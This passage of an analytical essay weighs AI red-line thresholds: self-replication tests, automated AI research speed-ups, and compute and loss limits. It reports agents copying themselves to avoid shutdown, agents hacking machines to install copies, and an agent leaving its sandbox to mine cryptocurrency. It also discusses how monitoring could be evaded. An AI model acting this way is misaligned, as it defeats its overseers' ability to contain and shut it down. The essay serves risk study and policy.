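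RepliBench is more reliable for showing that a model cannot replicate than for showing that it can, because its tasks are simplified and separate from one another. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to. Another 2025 benchmark, *SOCK*, grades replication and persistence in levels. Drafters could attach a different consequence to each level, which would suit an ability that develops in stages.

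### The Fudan studies

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI had already crossed this threshold. They tested agents built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Each agent was told to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device, without further human help. A trial succeeded if a separate working copy was running at the end. The Qwen agent succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama agent in five. Neither model refused. In one failed trial, an agent responded to a suspected conflict between programs by shutting down the model it was running on.

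With only ten trials, Llama's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. The bigger problem is that the setup made replication easy. Each agent started in a folder that contained its own weights and program, on a machine with enough computing power for two copies. It needed no money, identity or new computer, and nobody was trying to stop it. The researchers also reported that an agent had copied itself to avoid shutdown, but they had added code that responded to the shutdown signal by instructing the agent to replicate.

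The follow-up study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), partly answered these objections. It tested 32 models. Each agent had to request a separate virtual machine, move its files there, install missing software and start a copy that answered messages. The researchers deliberately left some required packages off the agent's list. Eleven models succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two succeeded in seven. One model small enough to run on a personal computer succeeded in three. Success rose with general ability, as measured by scores on a public benchmark (a correlation of 0.69).

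The instructions still contained the login details for the new machine, and the weights were still available. "No human intervention" is accurate for the period after the experiment began, but people had already completed several of the stages by then. The figure of 11 also depends on counting one success in ten trials as enough. Requiring success in half the trials would shorten the list.

Pan and his co-authors argue that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported low risk because they did not get the best performance out of their models. They could be right, since their own agent was fairly ordinary and planned three steps ahead. However, they also say that OpenAI's and DeepMind's tests involved installing a different, smaller model and included steps such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet or a cloud account, so the results are not directly comparable. The Fudan studies show that even modest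 models of 2024 could manage the fourth stage in easy conditions, which is a much narrower result than the first paper's title suggests.

They also report some cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. If this happens reliably, it is more worrying than the success rates, because it concerns the agent's propensity to replicate, which a threshold on ability would not measure.

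### Replication by breaking in

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, published a harder test. Agents had to break into other computers and install working copies of themselves, which then had to continue to the next machine, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Within 12 months, the success rate of Anthropic's best models rose from 6% to 81%, and the rate for OpenAI's best models rose from zero to 33%.

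The researchers told the agents to replicate, gave them tools and chose targets with known weaknesses. An outside group would not normally have the weights of a closed model like Claude, so the agents running on Claude presumably installed some other model. Whether that counts as replication depends on the definition. The Beijing clause covers new systems of "similar or greater abilities", which would exclude a much weaker model. A weaker model could still do damage, but it might be unable to replicate further.

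The table sets out how much of each stage the researchers supplied.

| Stage | Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Palisade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Identity | Not needed | Login details supplied | Agent had to obtain access |
| Computing power | Same machine | New virtual machine on request | Agent had to break into weak targets |
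| Weights | In the agent's folder | In the agent's folder | Available to copy |
| Persistence | Copying on a prepared order | Some trials with a threat of shutdown | Copy continued to the next machine |

Money is missing from all three. Breaking in makes it unnecessary, at least until the owner of the computer notices.

### Tests of earning money

The best-known proposal for testing whether an AI can earn money comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. In 2023 he suggested giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. He wanted a modern replacement for the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. The measure is clear, but it would be far too high as a replication threshold, because a system can pay for a server long before it can increase its money tenfold. The rules would also have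 to specify whether a person may open the bank account.

Tests can also use simulated businesses, which are cheaper to run. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents manage a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, more than the one human who tried it, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Averages are therefore a poor guide to survival, because an agent that goes bankrupt in its third month cannot pay for a server in the fourth, however well it did earlier.

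The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) is closer to real work. It gives agents freelance projects that clients paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. If clients pay only for acceptable work, an agent with that success rate has to charge 40 times the cost of an attempt in order to break even, while one that succeeded half the time would have to charge only twice the cost. Freelance rates for skilled work could easily cover twice the cost, although the index doesn't test whether agents can find clients, win their trust and collect the money.

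Replication depends on whether a copy earns more than it costs to run. If each copy made a 10% surplus every month and spent it on more copies, the population would double in a little over seven months. It would stop growing if the authorities and cloud companies shut down slightly more than 9% of the copies each month. A threshold for acquiring resources could therefore be much lower than Suleyman's, but the danger of crossing it also depends on how quickly people find and remove copies.

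An AI system can also acquire resources without earning them. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which researchers linked to Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. A test that counts only honest income would miss such cases.

### Hard cases

An agent whose owner pays for its server has not acquired resources, however long it runs. If it starts a second copy on the owner's account without asking, it has copied itself without explicit approval but with the assistance of the owner's account. This poses little danger because the owner can close the account. A good definition would require the copy to run on hardware that the owner does not control.

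A model that copies its weights inside a prepared sandbox has both approval and assistance, since researchers requested the copy and built the sandbox. The copying therefore doesn't violate the Beijing clause on the "act" reading. On the "ability" reading, the result is evidence about the model's ability to complete the stages researchers left to it.

An AI agent that does paid freelance work and buys its own computing time is harder to classify. Earning money and obtaining computing power both worry people, but the agent's owner may have fully agreed to them. If the agent only extends its running time, it has acquired resources but has not replicated. If it uses a closed model, the developer can still cut it off. An agent with an open-weight model and payment accounts that its owner cannot freeze would be very close to the threshold, even before it copied itself.

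Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a larger-scale test of the definition. *Smokey, This is not 'Nam* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a Reuters report from February 2026 that the site had exposed private messages between agents, the email addresses of more than 6,000 owners and over a million credentials. The essay presents Moltbook as part of the evidence that AI is already far past the replication line. This seems too strong, because the agents had owners, and a large number of agents is not replication if people set them up. Moltbook does show how many agents people will run with broad permissions and little supervision. Leaked credentials could also let a system avoid identity checks, which would make replication easier without any change in the model.

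The same essay says that debates about replication keep turning into arguments over what counts, while deployment continues. That fairly describes the dispute over the Fudan papers, and it is a reason to settle the definition beforehand. Under one possible definition, the model would start with internet access but no money, accounts or spare machine. It would cross the threshold if, in any of 20 attempts, it got a copy of similar ability running on hardware outside its operator's control and kept it running for 30 days while a team tried to remove it. Testers would have to simulate the banks and cloud companies, so they would still be guessing how the real ones would respond. Also, 20 failures would rule out only success rates above about 14%.

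### Replication in company frameworks

Companies took replication seriously as a threshold at first. As late as early 2025, Pan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic placed it at the highest level of risk in their threat models. OpenAI listed self-replication with minimal human instruction among its critical risks.

Autonomous replication has since lost much of this status, and at Anthropic and OpenAI it no longer triggers safeguards on its own. According to the website Live in the Future, Anthropic first treated replication as a trigger for ASL-3, its second-strictest tier of safeguards. By late 2024 it was only a "checkpoint", which Anthropic would note without automatically tightening safeguards. Version 3 of the company's policy dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds in February 2026. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 moved autonomous replication from the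 risks that trigger safeguards to a list of areas for further research.

The scientists' attention has shifted as well. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* describes a later statement from the Dialogues that focuses on cyberattacks and biological misuse and mentions loss of control as one of the broader challenges ahead.

It looks bad that companies demoted the threshold while models were getting better at most of its stages. A more charitable explanation is that replication had always stood in for general autonomy, and companies came to think automated AI research was the more dangerous form of it. Both could be true. A company that had kept the threshold would also have needed new tests. *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* quotes Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 4.6 had "saturated most of our automated evaluations" for autonomy,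 so those evaluations could no longer rule out the next level.

### Is it the right line?

The main argument for this threshold is that shutdown becomes unreliable beyond it. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warns in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that the world is rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. After most other failures, the developer can still withdraw the model and try again. An earlier statement from the Dialogues, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, proposed that crossing a red line should lead to the immediate termination of a system and all its copies. Once a system has replicated, termination may no longer work, so the threshold has to apply to the ability to replicate.

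Replication is also fairly concrete. A model that cannot rent and maintain a server by itself probably cannot conduct a long campaign against people who are trying to stop it, so ruling out replication also rules out many more demanding capabilities. Once a copy is running on servers outside its developer's control, the developer can no longer limit what tools it has or who trains it further, so earlier test results become less informative.

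Critics can reply that replication is not enough to cause a catastrophe. AISI itself says the possible consequences range from a nuisance like a malignant spam bot to costly cyberattacks. A model's size also makes replication harder. The copy in Palisade's test involved a file of about 119 gigabytes, and experts told Live Science that moving so much data through a monitored network would probably attract attention. One of them, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too many resources to replicate feasibly at present. Small models spread most easily, but they are also the least capable. This is reassuring for now, but small models keep improving, and the 2026 incidents in which agents escaped developers' test environments suggest that containment cannot be relied on.

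Replication isn't necessary for harm, either. A model could help a novice make a weapon, or sabotage its developer's research, without leaving the company's servers. People could also steal the weights and run copies themselves. Watkins thinks criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks are a more realistic near-term concern than a model roaming the internet.

The shutdown argument is hardest to apply to open-weight models. Once a developer has published the weights, thousands of people may hold copies, and nobody can recall them all, even if the model cannot replicate itself. For these models, a replication threshold is useful only before publication, and the tests should concentrate on money, identity and persistence, since anyone can supply the weights. For closed models, the developer's control depends above all on keeping the weights inside the company. A threshold on the model's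 ability to get them out, tested against the company's actual defences, would be narrower than the Beijing clause and much easier to check.

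## Automated AI research as a threshold

OpenAI and Anthropic no longer treat replication as a trigger for safeguards, but both have kept a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This ability affects how soon a developer reaches every other threshold. Some economic models predict that automating AI research could produce in months the progress that would take many years at the current rate, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

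Under the buffer formula, faster research would lower the alarm levels for other thresholds. In the earlier example with a six-month wait for safeguards, the measure doubled every four months and the alarm was set at 21% of the danger level. If research goes twice as fast, the measure doubles every two months and the alarm drops to about 4%. If research goes five times as fast, the alarm drops to 0.04%, which most tests could not distinguish from no ability.

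Salib (2026) questions whether this is where the danger lies, and warns in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that focusing on insignificant paths to danger could lead people to overlook the most significant ones. An AI with its own aims might fear a more capable successor, as people do, because the successor might not share those aims. This is a reason to doubt that AI systems would improve themselves on their own initiative, but it is less relevant to research that a company orders, since an obedient model can speed that up too.

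### The developers' wording

OpenAI's wording is the definition of the "Critical" level in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025). At that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, quotes and criticises the definition. Anthropic's threshold comes from its July 2026 policy, as paraphrased by Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The Google DeepMind entry describes the risk but sets no cut-off. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) quote it from the company's February 2025 framework.

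| Developer | Wording | Terms left open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Either a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a model that causes a "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" | superhuman; generational; sustainably; several months |
| Anthropic | Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation by AI is a plausible cause | overall progress; sustained; contributed much; plausible |
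| Google DeepMind | Misuse of models "capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress", which could lead to "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models" | accelerating (by how much); unsafe; powerful |

Only the factors of five and two are exact, and they multiply inexact baselines. OpenAI, as an example, counts the step from its model o1 to o3 as one generation and says a fivefold speed-up would shorten such a step to four weeks, which implies a baseline of about 20 weeks. Anthropic's baseline depends on when AI began to contribute substantially. A later date could add a period of faster progress to the baseline, which would raise the threshold.

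Anthropic's definition includes progress that the company expects, so a forecast can be enough to cross its threshold. OpenAI's speed test requires the acceleration to have already lasted for months.

### The Bare Minimum Mitigations thresholds

Clymer and his co-authors based their paper on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. It was partly a response to the Beijing clause on self-improvement, which left the criteria for meaningful human approval unclear. The group agreed on two thresholds, each with two safeguards that developers should have in place before reaching it.

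A laboratory reaches Threshold One when it would lose more productivity by going without AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, it should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its models, even if agents do most of the work. It should also be able to detect agents misusing computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. The worry is that misaligned agents could falsify safety experiments or plant bugs in code without anyone noticing.

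Threshold Two concerns speed. AI agents cross it if they can improve to catastrophic capabilities under three conditions:

- it takes them about a year or less;
- they use less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training;
- they have no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.

Before this point, developers should rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, meaning risks that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They should also be able to stop both well-funded attackers and the AI systems themselves from taking the weights out of the company.

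The suggested indicators for Threshold One are how much code agents write, whether they can do tasks that take researchers weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them. For Threshold Two, the paper adds the pace of algorithmic progress, controlled trials of how much agents help employees, and the rate of improvement on tests of dangerous capabilities. It proposes no specific metric for Threshold Two because developers might be unable to tell whether a trend will continue. It calls both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

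Threshold One is more exact than anything in the companies' wording, but it measures how much a laboratory depends on agents, which is different from how much research they have automated. Dependence can grow simply because people reorganise their work around agents. A laboratory would probably suffer more from losing its compilers, the programs that turn code into something a computer can run, than from losing half its staff, yet nobody thinks compilers have automated AI research. The threshold is also hard to test, because no company will lay off half its researchers to do so.

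### Why the measures disagree

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to eight, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times faster. The laboratory could truthfully report that AI has sped up 80% of the work, that this work goes ten times faster, or that the whole project goes 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would go only five times faster unless AI also sped up the other 20 days of work.

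That calculation covers labour alone, and AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa (2026), in a METR note with which some colleagues disagree, uses a rough model in which the pace of research is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If compute stays fixed and labour becomes 3.6 times as productive, the pace roughly doubles, which would put the laboratory in the example at a twofold threshold. A fivefold speed-up would require labour to become about 19 times as productive. The exponents are uncertain, but under any model of this kind, the overall speed-up is much smaller than the speed-up of the researchers.

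The **share of code written by AI** is easy to count but is a poor measure of speed. It cannot rise above 100%, so it stops changing just as automation becomes most interesting. The volume of code is more informative. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimates that if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, they get about 2.8 times as much research done (the square root of eight). With compute fixed, this means the pace of research is about 1.8 times as fast. One laboratory can therefore report a factor of 8, 2.8 or 1.8, depending on the measure.

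Kwa finds that his estimate of 2.8 barely changes if coding and other work are closer substitutes or closer complements than he assumed. It is more sensitive to the quality of the code. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though that figure is very uncertain. If AI makes Anthropic's code equally wordy, the estimate falls to around two. Researchers may also be writing a lot of code that is barely useful. Kwa's central guess is 2.5, which would probably put Anthropic past Threshold One, since its researchers would produce less than half as much without agents.

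The length of task that agents can complete has grown very quickly. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold a year, but notes that the underlying tasks only cover coding. Research also includes work at which agents perform unevenly. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving running trained models. The overall speed depends heavily on the tasks agents fail, as in the 100-day project, and a single time horizon doesn't show how performance differs between tasks.

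**Researchers' own estimates** cover all of their work, but they have a poor record. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) concluded that a second study probably understated the benefit because it was missing the tasks that developers most wanted to do with AI. Surveys can cover those tasks, but they again rely on people's own estimates. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated a median fourfold gain in their output. METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

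The **speed of algorithmic progress** is the measure closest to what the thresholds are about. It can be measured as the time better methods take to halve the computing power needed for a given result. According to the LessWrong critique of OpenAI, the research group Epoch AI's 95% interval for pretraining runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That range is about threefold, so a doubling of the pace could easily go unnoticed. The estimate also leaves out later training, which has produced many of the recent gains.

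Even a clear acceleration in AI progress would not show that AI caused it. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures of capability. The cause seems to have been reasoning models, which people developed to work through a problem at length before answering. A threshold for automated research therefore needs a way to separate AI's contribution from the effects of good human ideas and bigger budgets.

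### The evidence from 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The figure measures how long agents ran, in eight-hour days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, described it as more than three days of research output for each day of human work, which is a much stronger claim. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full workday to OpenAI's count, and so does one that takes eight hours to do an hour's worth of human work.

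OpenAI's other figures suggest real but limited automation. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though available compute had also grown a lot. Agents succeeded more often than in January at most levels of difficulty. Yet more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what agents produced was high-level planning. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. In a follow-up that November, OpenAI sorted its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs included lines of code and experiments, which are not the same as progress, but also an index of model capability.

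METR tried to measure progress more directly at Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

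The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

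That guess matters because Anthropic's threshold requires AI to be a plausible cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that counting growth in the compute researchers use for experiments lowers AI's share to less than half. A company has good reason to buy more of this compute when its researchers become more productive. In the model Kwa uses, doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%.

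One could reply that AI still caused the increase if the company bought the compute because AI had made its researchers faster. The dispute is therefore partly about how to divide credit between two inputs that each make the other more useful, which more data would not settle. A threshold that depends on the cause of the increase has to include a rule for dividing the credit.

The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

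Anthropic's figures were very close to the cut-off. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

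By November, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, argues that the company already has. She may well be right, but METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the threshold refers to overall progress. METR's assessment and the threshold also use different baseline periods.

If the acceleration continues, the exact date of crossing the threshold will matter less. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the twofold speed-up is several months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario of rapid automation, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

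Cotra also gives a naive extrapolation that puts superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds, with each gain in speed helping to bring about the next. Both extrapolations start from METR's assessment of one laboratory, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

### Would anyone notice in time?

The LessWrong critique calls OpenAI's threshold "hardly falsifiable", since the framework does not define a generational improvement or say how many months "several" means. It also objects that OpenAI would recognise that it had crossed the threshold only after the fact. If "several months" means six, progress at five times the 2024 pace would by then amount to two and a half years' worth (the post rounds this to three). At four weeks per generation, OpenAI would have built about six new generations of models before the speed test confirmed that it should stop.

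The framework's other test, a superhuman research agent, is meant to give earlier warning. According to the critique, the framework doesn't describe this test any further, and a model that already does research better than the best people would come too late to serve as a warning. The post adds that self-improvement was the only tracked risk for which OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 listed no outside evaluators.

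"Hardly falsifiable" is a bit too strong. If OpenAI released a new model every four weeks for half a year, each as far ahead of its predecessor as o3 was of o1, almost everyone would agree that it had crossed the threshold. The difficulty is with less extreme cases, such as a new model every seven weeks with unclear gains, where a company facing a halt could choose the interpretation under which it hasn't crossed.

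OpenAI could also defend the factor of five as easier to recognise than a factor of two. METR's interval for Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8, includes two but is well below five. A higher threshold leaves less room for dispute but gives later warning, which may come too late to be useful. Developers could use both, with a low threshold for stronger safeguards and outside review, and a higher one for a halt.

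The critique instead proposes halting when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. An independent body would decide. This threshold is much more exact, but two months is about 350 working hours, and METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. If the time horizon doubled every 3.5 months from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would reach two months of work in about 17 months, so somebody would have to build much longer test tasks quickly.

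### Whether human approval is enough

The Beijing clause forbids a system to improve itself without human approval and assistance. Read literally, it might allow a laboratory to automate everything except a person's click on "approve". If approval takes 2% of the time research used to take and AI does the rest almost instantly, research could go up to 50 times faster. A person who approves 200 changes in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each on average.

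Under the other definitions, a reviewer's approval makes little difference. OpenAI and Anthropic set their thresholds by speed, so a reviewer keeps the companies below the threshold only by slowing the work down. Threshold Two in the Bare Minimum paper explicitly allows a handful of human helpers.

OpenAI can reply that its staff do far more than approve, since they also set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The frequent interventions in longer tasks support this. Even a reviewer who understands only part of the work can refuse to continue, and that ability is worth preserving. But competition pushes companies to hand over more decisions, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doubts that current safeguards can keep up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*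 describes an essay in which he writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

Clymer and his co-authors would require developers to understand the safety-critical details themselves, rather than just sign off on them, and not to rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. A company could test this by mixing flawed research proposals with real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones its reviewers reject. Reviewers who catch most of the flaws are exercising control, but they will probably need hours for each proposal, so the company would have to accept slower research. Some proposed rules would impose a delay directly by requiring a waiting period before a model may help improve its successor.

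## Training compute and pretraining loss as substitute thresholds

METR needed 11 weeks to estimate how much AI had sped up research at one company, and nobody can test a model for replication until the model exists. Regulators therefore often prefer a number that is available sooner. A developer has to plan a model's training compute before training begins, and can measure its pretraining loss during training. Both numbers are proxies for capability, so they work as thresholds only if capability tracks them closely and continues to do so once developers have a reason to stay under a limit.

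### Compute thresholds in law

For pretraining, a common approximation of the number of operations is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text that the model learns to predict. A model with 200 billion weights that trains on 8.3 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations. The developer has to choose both numbers in order to book the chips, so it can report the total before the model exists, and nobody has to agree on what the model will be able to do.

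Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission. It must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also classify models trained with less compute as posing systemic risk.

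California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their training compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In California, a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training one model above that threshold. It must then publish a report with each new model of that size and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

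None of the three laws forbids a model merely because it exceeds the figure. That is sensible for such a crude measure, since a false alarm only requires the company to do some testing and paperwork. Justifying a halt at the same figure would require much better evidence that compute predicts danger.

### The same ability for less compute

The main objection to compute thresholds is that better methods keep reducing the compute a given ability requires. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many of them far less. 机器之心 reports that these included models that had advanced the frontier.

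California's law probably still covers Anthropic, because one larger model is enough and McCandlish wrote only "most". But the law would not require Anthropic to publish a report with each new smaller model, however capable it is.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked legislators to lower the figure to 10²⁵ operations. This would help for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given ability halves every 4.5 to 14.3 months. A tenfold reduction takes about 3.3 halvings, so an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ in about 15 months to four years. Legislators would then have to lower the figure again, and each reduction would cover more small developers whose models pose little danger.

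Training compute also leaves out the computing power a model uses when it answers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering, which weakens rules that treat the scale of pretraining as the limit on capability. He also suspected that gains from pretraining were stalling, which OpenAI's figures below contradict, but his point about reasoning still holds.

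These objections concern the compute in a single training run. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶, even if nothing limited the pace of its internal research. He also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning (in which a model attempts problems and the developer reinforces the good attempts). A limit on a company's total compute, which some proposals for pausing or slowing AI include, would therefore be harder to avoid than a limit on each run.

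### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting text that it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. Repeating this for every token and averaging the results gives

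L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens),

where n is the number of tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^L, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

Suppose a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%. Their losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, for an average of 1.03 and a perplexity of about 2.8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero and a perplexity of one.

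Loss has several advantages as a threshold. It remains informative even when models get most benchmark questions right, and it reflects a broad range of abilities, including some that nobody has thought to test. Developers can forecast it fairly well from smaller training runs and check it as training proceeds. They could in principle stop training before reaching the limit, so a limit on loss might need a smaller buffer than a limit on time horizons.

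### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss as a shared measure on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training one very good predictor of text, so progress in prediction is the thing to track. He published figures that could show competitors where OpenAI stood, and wrote that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern.

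KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own internal source code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These differences look small when converted to probabilities. GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%.

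Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, but writes that he does not know what they will be. He also expects current ways of checking a model's alignment to get worse, including chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He proposes that developers adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Further limits would follow.

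This is an if-then commitment, but not yet a bright line. It specifies a measure, a consequence and, unlike most thresholds, the kind of event that would end the consequence. But it has no cut-off, since Pachocki does not say that the first limit should be 0.70, and nobody is assigned to decide whether a model has crossed it. Several OpenAI employees replied to early criticism that they were not making a specific proposal.

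The milestone may be harder to define than the limit. "A successor to chain-of-thought monitoring" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, because somebody would have to judge afterwards whether a new method was good enough. A company waiting to resume training would want that judgement to be lenient. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, a sincere version of the proposal could halt training indefinitely.

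### How much notice a limit gives

METR plotted OpenAI's figures against time and fitted two straight lines. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

OpenAI would take 0.06 ÷ 0.022, or about 2.7 years, to go from 0.76 to a limit of 0.70 at the old rate, but only 0.06 ÷ 0.156 years, or about 4.6 months, at the new one. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November, which leaves about two and a half months at that rate. Developers would have that long to agree on the limit and invent a better way to monitor models before the limit delayed anyone, and agreeing on the wording alone could easily take longer.

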